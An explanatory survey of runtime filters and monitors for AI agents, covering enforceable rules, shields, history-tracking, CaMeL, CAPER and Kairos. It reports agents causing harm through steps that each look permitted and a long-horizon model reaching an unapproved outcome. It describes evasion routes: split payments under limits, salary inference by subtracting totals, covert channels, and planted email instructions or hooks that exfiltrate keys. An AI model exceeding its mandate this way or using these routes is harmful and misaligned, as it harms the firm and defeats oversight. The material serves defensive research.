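- The filter can work out, from the history and those answers, whether the run so far still complies.

The filter can then simply block exactly those actions that would break the rule. The proof that no other rules are enforceable resembles the argument about the first payment. If a rule is not a safety property, there is some forbidden run that, at every step, could still become a permitted one. A transparent filter has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

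Ray also shows that a filter cannot enforce any additional rules by making random choices, by replacing actions instead of blocking them, or by asking a person who always answers with an action that keeps the run compliant. He makes no claim about people who make mistakes.

This theorem is about an ideal filter. Real filters sometimes misjudge whether an email contains personal data, and Ray separately analyses judges that make errors. The preprint has probably had less scrutiny than the results from 2000 and 2005, but its main theorem is close to them, and Ray credits them for the classical part.

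His other theorems of this kind concern the rulebook. A firm with 200 rules may want to know that none of them is dead, meaning that no sequence of actions could ever trigger it. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for every rulebook if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. A rulebook can therefore run one step of a chosen program each time the agent acts, and include a rule that forbids an action only if the program halts. Deciding whether that rule can ever apply would require solving the halting problem.

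The filter can still enforce such a rulebook by updating its counters at each action and checking whether the action is allowed.

Ray then describes a more limited language for which an algorithm can always find the answer. Counters may only go up, each rule compares a counter only with a fixed number, and the counters for one recipient do not affect those for another. If a rule sets a limit of £5,000, all totals above £5,000 are equivalent, so the algorithm has a finite number of cases to consider. It needs to examine only one recipient, because the rest behave the same way. The language can express the access rule, spending limits, and a rule that users must log in before they read a file. The memory needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the rulebook, but the calculation could take a very long time.

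Basin and colleagues found a comparable boundary for a different question, whether a monitor can enforce a given rule. An algorithm can always answer this for rules that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, but not for every rule in the next larger standard class, the context-free languages. That class includes rules about matching pairs nested to any depth.

### When blocking causes the harm

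Ray assumes that blocking an action has no external effect. Similarly, in Schneider's theory, a monitor that is stricter than a safety property requires still enforces that property. But Schneider warned that the extra strictness could have significant adverse consequences. His extreme case is a policy that forbids every run.

Whether a block is harmless depends on what happens during the delay. A supplier can usually wait a day for £480. But suppose the assistant tries to file the firm's tax return at 23:50 on the day it is due, and the filter holds it because it contains financial data. The manager is asleep, so referring the decision to her has the same effect as refusing. By morning, the firm owes a penalty. A table of misses and false blocks would count this as one false block, the same as a newsletter delayed by an hour.

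A car makes the problem easy to calculate. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour, towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed and b is the braking rate, the distance it needs to stop is

d = v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

A filter checks each command from the driving program and first objects when the car is 30 metres from the wall. If it merely blocks the command "keep going", the car rolls on at nearly full speed. Even if it applies the brakes fully and at once, the speed at the wall will be

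√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = √100 = 10 metres per second.

The rule "never hit the wall" is a safety property. At 30 metres, the car had not broken the rule and no command had caused visible damage, but the last chance to obey it had passed at 40 metres. Like the tick of the clock, the collision is an event that the filter can observe but not prevent.

The filter therefore has to brake before the car reaches the 40-metre mark, rather than just refuse a command. Ray's result that replacing actions adds no enforceable rules doesn't apply here, because it assumes that doing nothing is always safe.

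### Shields and backup controllers

Engineers deal with moving machines by making sure that a safe way out always remains. A backup controller is a simple, well-understood program that can bring the machine to safety, for example by braking in a straight line. Let S be the set of situations from which the backup can still do this, and let f(s, a) be the situation that follows if the machine takes action a in situation s. The filter uses the rule:

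allow a if f(s, a) is in S; otherwise, hand over to the backup.

If the machine starts in S, it stays there, because either the proposed action keeps it in S or the backup takes over while it can still succeed. For the car, S contains every situation in which the distance to the wall is at least v² / (2b).

Suppose the filter checks the car every half second, during which it travels 10 metres at full speed. At 52 metres from the wall, the driving program issues a command to keep going. That would leave 42 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. At 42 metres, the same command would leave only 32, so the backup takes over and brakes, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall. The filter treated the same command differently because the car was closer to the wall.

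Shields, the action-replacing filters from robotics and reinforcement learning, apply the same idea to systems that learn. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) notes that an algorithm can construct them from a safety property. In the version Alshiekh and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018, the designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. The algorithm treats this environment as an opponent in a game and finds the situations in which the shield can guarantee the rule whatever the environment does. In use, the shield overrides an action only if it would lead outside those situations. The guarantee does not depend on how the learning system chooses its actions, so the system can be arbitrarily complicated.

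The guarantee depends on the model. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A filter whose model still uses 5 will let the car get within 42 metres of the wall before braking, and the car will hit the wall at 8 metres per second. If the designer uses 4 from the start, the filter will brake at 52 metres, which is earlier than necessary on a dry road. The designer therefore still has to trade misses against false blocks when deciding how pessimistic the model should be.

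Ray points out that shields assume both a condition that a computer can check exactly and a finite or probabilistic model of the surroundings. A car on a test track comes fairly close to meeting both assumptions. An office assistant doesn't, because its surroundings include suppliers, banks and colleagues, and there is no equivalent of the braking formula for them.

The principle can still help with particular jobs. When the assistant replaces a bank mandate, for example, the filter could stop it from closing the old one until the bank has accepted the new one, so that a later block would not leave the firm unable to pay anyone. Somebody has to work out the order of steps for each job in advance, and this order fails if the bank does not allow two mandates at once.

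## Can harm be spread over actions that are each permitted?

A filter that enforces its policy perfectly will still allow harm that no rule describes, and most rules describe a single action. Some harms result only from the sum or combination of several actions. To stop these, the filter needs a record of earlier actions. The firm has to decide what to record, how long to keep it, and whose actions to cover.

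Most filters in use judge one call at a time and keep no such record. Taneja and Weber concede that, even with better patterns, their own engine could not detect a property that exists only across several commands.

### Forty small payments

Suppose the filter blocks any payment above $1,000. The office assistant could still send out $36,000 in 40 payments of $900. It might do this without trying to get around the limit, for example if a fault made it pay the same invoice every time it checked its inbox.

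A running total repairs this. If T is the total paid so far this week, a is the proposed payment and L is the weekly limit, the rule is:

allow the payment if T + a ≤ L.

With a limit of $5,000, the filter allows five payments of $900 and blocks the sixth. It has to store only the running total, but if that total resets at midnight on Sunday, the assistant can pay $4,500 just before midnight and another $4,500 just after. Adding up the previous seven days' payments each time prevents this, though the filter must then store the date and amount of each recent payment. Neither version stops smaller losses from accumulating, since $4,500 a week comes to $234,000 a year.

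The total must also cover every agent that can spend the money. If the firm adds a second assistant whose filter keeps its own total, the two can pay $9,000 a week without either exceeding its limit. Sharing one total solves this only if each filter checks and updates it in a single operation. Otherwise, both might read a total of $4,000, approve $900 each, and bring the real total to $5,800. A safer method is to add each payment to the total before sending it and subtract it if the payment fails.

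Small error rates add up in the same way. Taneja and Weber consider an agent that an operator trusts to act unattended because at most 0.5% of its actions fail. If the rate is exactly 0.5% and failures are independent, then over 1,000 actions the operator should expect five failures, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Taneja and Weber advise operators to decide how many failures they can accept in a quarter and work back to a limit for each action.

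### Two totals that reveal a salary

Suppose the assistant may report total salaries for any group of at least five employees but may not reveal anyone's individual pay. The manager of another department asks for the total for a team of ten and gets £620,000. Later she asks for the total for nine of them and gets £565,000. Each answer follows the rule, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the tenth person's salary, £55,000.

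To catch this, the filter has to record which people each total covered, because a count of her questions would not be enough. It has to keep that record for as long as the salaries are secret and anyone might still have the earlier answer. The record must also include questions from everyone who might share answers, because two managers could each ask for one total.

The filter could refuse any total whose group differs from an earlier group by one person, but that isn't enough. Suppose Ann earns £55,000, Ben £60,000 and Cal £65,000. Someone asks for the total for all ten people, then for three totals that leave out Ann and Ben, Ann and Cal, and Ben and Cal. Subtraction gives £115,000, £120,000 and £125,000 for the three pairs, so Ann's salary is

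(115,000 + 120,000 − 125,000) / 2 = £55,000.

For questions about totals, the filter can test exactly whether the answers together would reveal one person's salary. It writes each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person included, and uses linear algebra to check whether some combination of the rows isolates one person. The test uses only who is in each group, so a refusal reveals nothing about anyone's pay. However, the filter has no record of what people already know. Ben knows his own salary, so he can work out Ann's from any set of answers that reveals their combined pay.

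Differential privacy avoids this weakness by adding random noise to each answer. A number ε (epsilon) limits how much the presence of one person's record can change the probability of any answer:

P(answer with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without it),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.105. Under basic composition, the simplest way of accounting for repeated questions, the values of ε add up. A hundred questions at 0.1 therefore cost 10, which permits a factor of about 22,000 and protects almost nothing. A privacy budget is a ceiling on the total. With a budget of 1, the filter would answer ten questions at 0.1 and then stop. More refined accounting allows more questions for the same budget, but the cost still grows.

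The guarantee holds whatever people already know, but the noise can make the answers useless. If no salary exceeds £100,000, the standard method at ε = 0.1 adds an average error of £1 million to each total, which is more than the entire pay of a team that earns £620,000. A budget is more practical for statistics about very large groups. The budget also cannot be reset each month if the data stay the same, because people keep the old answers.

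Giving each agent a separate privacy budget has the same flaw as keeping separate payment totals. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses agents that pass their results from one to the next, and argues that each can stay within its own limit while the system as a whole leaks significantly more.

### The Chinese Wall

In the remaining example, the assistant reads a private file and then emails a client. The firm allows both actions, so to prevent a leak, the filter has to keep a record of what the assistant has read.

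David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a rule of this kind in 1989, the Chinese Wall model, for consultants who advise competing companies. The model keeps each company's confidential files in a separate dataset and puts competitors in the same conflict class. A consultant may start with any company. Once she has read files from one bank, she may read more from that bank or from an oil company, but not from a rival bank. Her permissions therefore depend on what she has already chosen to read.

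A rule that restricted only reading would still let information leak indirectly. Suppose Alice has read files from Bank A and an oil company, while Bob has read files from Bank B and the same oil company. If Alice copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's folder, Bob can read them there. The model therefore also restricts writing. A consultant may write to a company's files only if she has not read another company's files, not counting material with identifying details removed.

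*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a rule that bars an AI agent from retrieving one customer's records if it has already retrieved another's in the same session. Tallam points out that common policy engines decide each request independently, so they cannot express this rule unless something else supplies the session's history.

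For a human consultant, the wall has to last as long as the information is sensitive, because she can't forget it on request. A firm can restart an agent with an empty context, which would justify lifting the wall if the agent keeps no notes, memory or files from the earlier session. The writing rule is harder to follow in practice, because an assistant that has read files from two clients could no longer write to either client's folder. The firm would probably need a separate assistant for each client. Someone also has to keep the list of competitors up to date.

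### Tracking where data came from

The Chinese Wall restricts an agent because of what it has read, even when its next message has nothing to do with that material. A filter could block fewer harmless messages if it tracked the data instead, using labels like Tether's. The labels would follow the contents of the salary file into any notes the assistant makes from it. The filter would have to keep the labels for as long as the notes exist and apply them to every agent that can read the notes.

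Such tracking is difficult with language models because any sentence a model writes might depend on anything in its context. If the context contains a salary file and a lunch menu, a cautious tracker has to give every sentence the strictest label, which soon prevents the assistant from emailing anyone, even about lunch.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. A privileged model receives the trusted user request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted material. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

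Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in a client's latest email. The privileged model writes a plan to find the email, extract the address, fetch the notes and send them. When the interpreter reaches the second step, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If someone has planted "also send the salary file" in the email, that sentence cannot add a step to the plan.

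The email could still contain a false address, so the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could block sending the notes to anyone not permitted to read them. It could also block sending the client a summary of the salary file but allow a message about the meeting date, because the date would carry no salary tag.

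This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo under a strict policy, and attributes many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. The revised CaMeL paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL, also list its limits. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect a user who is tricked into pasting in a harmful instruction. It does not inspect the agent's final answer, which may repeat a planted instruction to a person who then follows it. Every tool needs its own policy, and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model adds more than ten seconds to a job that involves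 reading ten emails.

Covert channels also remain. If a plan fetches a web page once for every £1,000 of someone's salary, the website's owner can work out the salary by counting the visits, even though no request contains the figure. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or combining the requests into one.

Tags also do not measure quantity. Both salary totals come from the same file and may go to the same manager, so a policy that allows one will allow the other unless somebody adds a record of past answers. Likewise, each of the 40 payments could have a trustworthy source and an approved recipient.

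### Watching actions that the filter never blocks

To save time, a firm might run its filter only on emails and payments, which it may need to block, and let the assistant read files freely. When the assistant then proposes an email, the filter has no record of it reading the salary file, and so no basis for refusing. Tallam makes the general point that a system present only where it is meant to enforce a rule cannot build up the history its later decisions require. The filter should therefore record every read, even if it allows them all.

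Tallam proposes checks at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Tallam argues for this design but does not test it on a live agent. The test program covers only the core of the policy engine.

Recording everything is cheap for a filter that keeps totals or labels. It costs much more if a language model has to reread the history at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Over 100 steps, the judge would read

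1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

although the history itself contains only 100,000. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that a typical coding session reaches that length, and reduces the cost by storing earlier judgements and re-examining only what has changed. A firm could also give the judge a summary, but whoever designs the summary has to guess which details will matter later.

### Judging steps and judging runs

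*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compared the two approaches on ordinary office and technical tasks with no attacker. Claude Sonnet carried out each of 40 tasks several times in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs. The tasks fell into four categories: handling data, research and communication, system administration, and debugging code.

Their monitor kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules turned this record into a risk level. A run counted as a violation if, for example, the agent had accessed sensitive data and then done something irreversible over the network. They used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent at each risk level went on to commit a violation in each category of task. The monitor raised an alarm when the estimated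 probability was too high. They used the other 72 runs to compare it with simpler monitors, including a language model that judged each step without seeing the earlier ones.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught, of 38 | Safe runs flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 17 | 19 |
| Language model, one step at a time | 20 | 13 |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 22 | 16 |
| Running record and task category | 36 | 4 |

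The running record did far better, raising the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. But the comparison heavily favours it, because the monitor calculates risk using the same rules that define a violation. These rules are also not based on message contents, so an agent that read a customer file and sent a properly cleaned summary could count as a violator.

The task category may explain most of the result. Of the 186 violations in the full set, 180 occurred in data handling or communication, where only 20 runs were safe. Flagging every run in those two categories, regardless of the agent's actions, would catch 97% of violations and wrongly flag 12% of safe runs. On its test runs, the published monitor caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The study is therefore weak evidence that tracking the history improves detection. It does suggest that showing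 a judge a few earlier steps is not enough, since this added two correct detections and three false alarms.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the problem is common. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects and judged each completed run by its commands and the changes it left behind. Steps that looked harmless individually combined to cause harm in 15.0% of runs where nobody had planted an instruction and the risk came from the agent's own choice of method, and in 24.1% of runs where the project's files contained a warning that the agent should have noticed. These figures exclude runs in which the agent achieved nothing useful or refused without good reason. The tasks deliberately contained hazards, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower. A language model made many of the judgements about combined harm, although a human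 check of a sample largely agreed with its overall labels.

A model that reads a whole run can still misjudge it. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best models reached an F1 score of only 76.7% when classifying complete runs as safe or unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A verdict on a complete run also comes too late to prevent harm during that run. *PASTABench* (2026) therefore has monitors decide after each step whether to intervene, based on the run so far, and provides 1,139 recorded runs for testing them.

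OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for long periods, whose steps each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company gives no numbers, and because it changed several safeguards at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the monitor.

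### Beyond one filter's history

A monitor that follows a whole run still starts afresh with the next one. On Monday the manager could ask for the total for ten people, and on Friday, in a new session, she could ask for the total for nine of them. A record for each user would include both requests, unless she made the second from a colleague's account.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests what happens when separate agents hold the pieces of a secret. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a list of purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can infer that a named customer is worried about his heart. In the paper's 119 scenarios, the questioner was a language model with a correct plan for combining the answers. The table shows how often the questioner failed to learn the secret.

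| Basis for each decision | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own data | 31.1% | 34.1% | 70.5% |
| Own data, sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8% | 39.1% | 92.1% |
| The same, with repeated votes by one agent | 97.1% | 92.7% | 81.1% |
| Pooled histories, with a vote by every agent | 86.5% | 89.9% | 88.0% |

In both voting methods, a single vote to refuse was enough. Repeated voting by a single agent, without any sharing, protected the secret better than pooling the histories for two of the three models. Much of pooling's large apparent gain may therefore come from giving the system more chances to refuse. The questioner did complete more harmless tasks with pooling (66% to 70%) than with repeated voting (57% to 66%).

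Within one firm, it often makes sense to keep the history with the resource that needs protection. The bank account can hold the payment total, and the salary database can record which totals it has given out. The record then covers every agent, session and user, including agents the firm adds later. But the database must either recognize when two accounts belong to the same person, or treat all its users as a single group that might share answers. The second choice is safer, but one department's questions could then use up the privacy budget for everyone.

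When actions are spread across organisations, there may be no place where they can all be seen together. Banks have long had this problem with cash. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add together the transactions they know one customer has made in a day. A customer who divides the money between several banks can stay below the threshold at each. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime, and investigators can combine records from different banks, but usually only after the money has moved.

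Suppose a recruiter's agent asks a company for a team's total pay, then asks the company's pension provider for the total without one employee. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that employee's pay. Each organisation's filter has a complete record of its own answers, and neither record contains both totals. Firms could pool their agents' histories to catch such patterns earlier, but the pool would contain confidential information about all of them and would need protection.

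## Can a filter foresee what an action will cause?

A filter has to judge an action before it has any effect, but even a complete record of an agent's actions covers only the past. The text of a command such as "run tidy" may not show what it will change. A filter can read a short build file, but it can do much less with a compiled program, which contains only machine instructions. The most direct way to find out what a command changes is to run it where any damage can be undone.

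### Running the command first

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a filter for coding agents. The agent works inside a container with no network connection. Each time it proposes a shell command, CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command there and records the system calls it makes, without yet giving the agent the output. CAPER condenses the record into a short effects report and gives it to a language model, the approver, together with the user's request, the conversation so far and the command.

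The approver answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason. If it allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and passes the reason to the agent. An allowed command runs only once, so the agent keeps exactly the files that the approver judged. Because the command runs before it is approved, nobody can change "tidy" between the approval and the run.

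The effects report has to be short because a raw record of system calls is mostly routine. On one set of tasks, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes and the median effects report was 0.9. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, the command's output, and any reads of protected files, such as stored passwords. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. If a program tried to send something, the report also lists the files the program had read beforehand. In one run, the agent started a script meant to check the project's software dependencies. The script read a file of credentials and then tried to reach the network, and the approver blocked it.

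Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of software projects with built-in hazards. They also built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, in which a user asks for something ordinary and names a tool to do it. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The harmful step is in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a filter that reads only the request and command receives the same input for both.

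The table compares CAPER with three of the other systems tested. Claude Code's automatic mode and gpt-oss-safeguard judge text. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of each command's changes and lets the agent undo them.

| Filter | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Hidden-tool tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
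| Claude Code's automatic mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

In the fairest comparison, CAPER replaced the built-in judge inside Claude Code and everything else stayed the same. The rate of harm fell by about a third on SABER, to 10.0%, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks. Wu and colleagues had corrected SABER's scoring rules, which sometimes counted harmless commands as harmful, but CAPER had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules too.

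Despite its success on SABER, CAPER lowered the share of tasks the agent completed without harm from 57.4% with no filter to 48.6%. The agent declined or paused more often. The share of runs that were neither harmful, nor completed, nor declined also rose, from about 14% to 26%, so in many runs the agent apparently failed to find another way to finish.

Wu and colleagues also tested the approver without an effects report. It let harm through in 17.6% of the hidden-tool tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They then gave it a prediction of the effects, which the same model had made from the command and the files it refers to. Harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with observed effects, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including every one with a compiled tool. Predicted effects can therefore help an approver stop harmful commands about as well as observed effects,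 but they are much less useful for recognizing harmless ones.

The hidden damage may have been unusually easy to recognise. The approver did even better when it received the effects report and the command without the user's request, with 1.0% harm and no safe twins blocked. An overwritten program file contained little more than the words "// removed", which looks wrong whatever the user wanted. But users often ask for deletions, and the approver then has to judge whether the command did more than they intended.

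### Two commands that did too much

In one of the hidden-tool tasks, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed the command, and the tool also overwrote a source file. Under CAPER, the effects report showed a comment replacing the file's only line of code and the file shrinking from 29 bytes to 11. The approver blocked the command, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

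In another task, the user asked for a database migration, a routine change to a database's structure. The agent's command also dropped three tables. The automatic mode allowed this too. CAPER's effects report did not list the tables, but it showed the database file shrinking from 32 kilobytes to 20, and the approver blocked the command because it would delete data without a backup. The agent then made a backup, ran only the migration script, and kept all the tables.

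The approver was lucky that the file shrank. A command that replaced the firm's payment records with false ones of the same length would be much harder to notice, because the effects report shows changed lines only for small text files. When Wu and colleagues removed those lines from the report, harm on the hidden-tool tasks rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and all of the increase came from tools that overwrote files.

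Running each command in a sandbox first adds little to the time and money a model-based approver already requires. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. At roughly ten commands per task, approvals make the user wait an extra half a minute or more. Each task cost 1.9 cents in total, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without effects reports and 0.6 cents for an agent with no filter.

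A single run also shows only what the command did that time. A program whose behaviour depends on the date may act differently next month, and a change that an agent spreads over several commands may look harmless at each step. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about CAPER and planned around it. CAPER covers only shell commands, so the surrounding harness has to check direct edits to files.

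The YoloFS results suggest that the agent is a poor judge of its own effects. The agent undid some changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those runs ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. YoloFS is meant to have a person review the accumulated changes before they become permanent, but the test had no reviewer. The 35.3% is therefore the share of tasks that would have left damage for the reviewer to find.

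### Checking the records instead

Many tools do one known thing, so a filter doesn't need to try them out first. Cancelling an airline booking, for example, sets its status to "cancelled". The filter does need to check the airline's database to find out whether the rules permit cancelling that booking. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a filter that reads the database before allowing a change. The filter's verdict becomes F(h, s, a), where s is the current state of the database.

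The study used simulated airline customer service, whose tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing any error message. The filter's four checks covered eligibility for cancellation, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

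The filter raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Blocking forbidden changes made the agent more successful because such a change usually left the database in the wrong state. In one task, the customer lied about the booking to get a cancellation. Agents with the filter handled the request correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The filter read the booking directly, so the lie did not affect its decision.

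Written checks are only as accurate as their rules. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. The filter also allows an action if a check crashes, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the tasks they had designed them for, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. A similar filter brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests.

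This kind of filter needs no copy of the airline's systems and makes no extra calls to a language model. But it would have allowed the database migration, because nobody had written a rule about the three tables. CAPER's approver detected the loss without such a rule, although CAPER needs a copy of whatever the command changes.

### Holding effects until there is more evidence

Sometimes even the observed effects of a command are ambiguous. In an example from *Kairos*, an online guide tells the agent to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many projects use hooks for good reasons, and this one becomes recognisably malicious only when it runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider.

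Kairos handles this by staging the hook in a temporary area and letting the agent work as though the hook were part of the project. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and attempts the transfer, which the policy blocks. A language model then reviews the sequence and discards the hook before it reaches the real project.

How long Kairos can wait depends on the effect.

| Effect | Treatment | Office example |
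|---|---|---|
| A change to a file in the working folder | Apply it to a copy, and keep or discard it later | Editing the invoice template |
| An outside request whose answer the agent doesn't need | Hold it and give the agent a stand-in answer | Sending a routine notice |
| An outside request whose answer the agent needs | Decide before sending it | Looking up a price on a website |
| A reply to the user | Let it through | Answering the manager |

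The stand-in answer lets the agent continue, much as an edit automaton reports success for a payment it has only queued. If Kairos later blocks the request, it notifies the agent that the request never went out. It cannot remove the false answer from the model's context, because it works with agents whose internals it cannot access. The prototype can also hold only one group of connected effects at a time, so when a new uncertain effect arrives, it must decide on the earlier group.

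On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. With a stricter version that refused everything the policy could not approve, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks, so holding effects and asking a reviewer recovered about half of its useful work. On a related benchmark, attackers who rewrote their planted instructions to get past the defence succeeded 8.8% of the time.

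Staging worked less well when the agent had to plan as it went. Agents under attack completed 37.1% of such tasks with Kairos, compared with a published 55.5% without a defence. Agents kept 90% of their usual success rate on tasks that continued past one held effect, and 62% on tasks that continued past two or more. An agent that works for a whole day could accumulate many held effects, and later steps might need any of them.

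These figures do not measure Kairos in its intended position. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers used an adapter that gave Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call, and declared in advance which tools were reversible. At the real boundary, Kairos would receive only file operations and network requests, and its policy could express fewer rules. The researchers did measure the delay there, which was about 2 milliseconds for a file operation and 1.2 for a network request.

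### What nobody can rehearse

Staging can delay an email, but it does not show what the email will cause. The approver can read the message and check the address before the email is sent, but cannot know whether the client will accept the price, forward the message to a competitor or cancel the contract. A full rehearsal would need a copy of everything that will react, and the firm has no copy of its client. It also cannot test one version of the message on the real client and then undo the effects.

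Actions that affect outside software are somewhat easier to test in advance. Some banks, for example, offer a test version of their payment service. A trial payment can show whether a request is well formed and how the service normally responds. But the test version does not hold the firm's real balance, and its data will not show that a fraudster opened the supposed supplier's account last week. The real service may also be busy or have changed since the bank last updated the test version.

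A filter can have a language model make up the missing answer, as the earlier system ToolEmu did for tools in general. Wu and colleagues object that this shows what the model expects a tool to do, which may differ from what the tool's code does. CAPER labels simulated network answers so that the approver doesn't mistake them for real ones. The label is useful, but the sandbox run may still differ from the real one. A script that would download a list of old customers and delete them might stop in the sandbox when the download fails, before deleting anything.

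The sandbox could allow downloads from approved sites, since CAPER could remove whatever arrived by restoring the snapshot. But that would not undo the download request, which would already have left the firm.

### Penalising side effects

Even a perfect rehearsal yields only a list of changes, and the filter still needs a way to determine which of them matter. CAPER uses a language model for this. Reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a general measure of side effects, so that designers don't have to list everything the agent must not damage.

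*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could hardly add one for every object a room might contain.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a penalty that applies to disruption in general. At each step, the agent receives

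task reward − β × d(current situation, baseline situation),

where d measures how far the agent has changed things and β sets how much that counts. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require damage, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking into a vase but not the reward for the omelette. A filter that blocked every action above a fixed value of d would lack this flexibility, and might never allow an omelette.

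Relative reachability measures the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other situations. For example, suppose a corridor has four squares, with a robot in square 1 and a box in square 2. The robot can push the box but cannot pull it or climb over it. Six arrangements are possible, and the robot can reach all of them from the start.

| Box in square | Robot in square | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
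| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 3 |

One push moves the box to square 3, and the box can never return to square 2. The robot can no longer reach one of the six arrangements, so d = 1/6. A second push moves the box to square 4 and raises the number of unreachable arrangements to three, so d = 1/2. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the starting arrangement, has its maximum value of 1 after either push. Under that measure, a robot that has pushed the box once has no reason to avoid pushing it again. The full version of relative reachability also counts arrangements that have become slower to reach.

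Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which considers goals instead of arrangements. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Suppose there are three such goals, each worth 1 while the robot can achieve it: the box in square 2, the box in square 3, and the robot in square 1. The first push rules out one goal, giving a penalty of 1/3, and the second push raises the penalty to 2/3. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, so a robot that picked up a key to more rooms would also receive a penalty.

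The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt.

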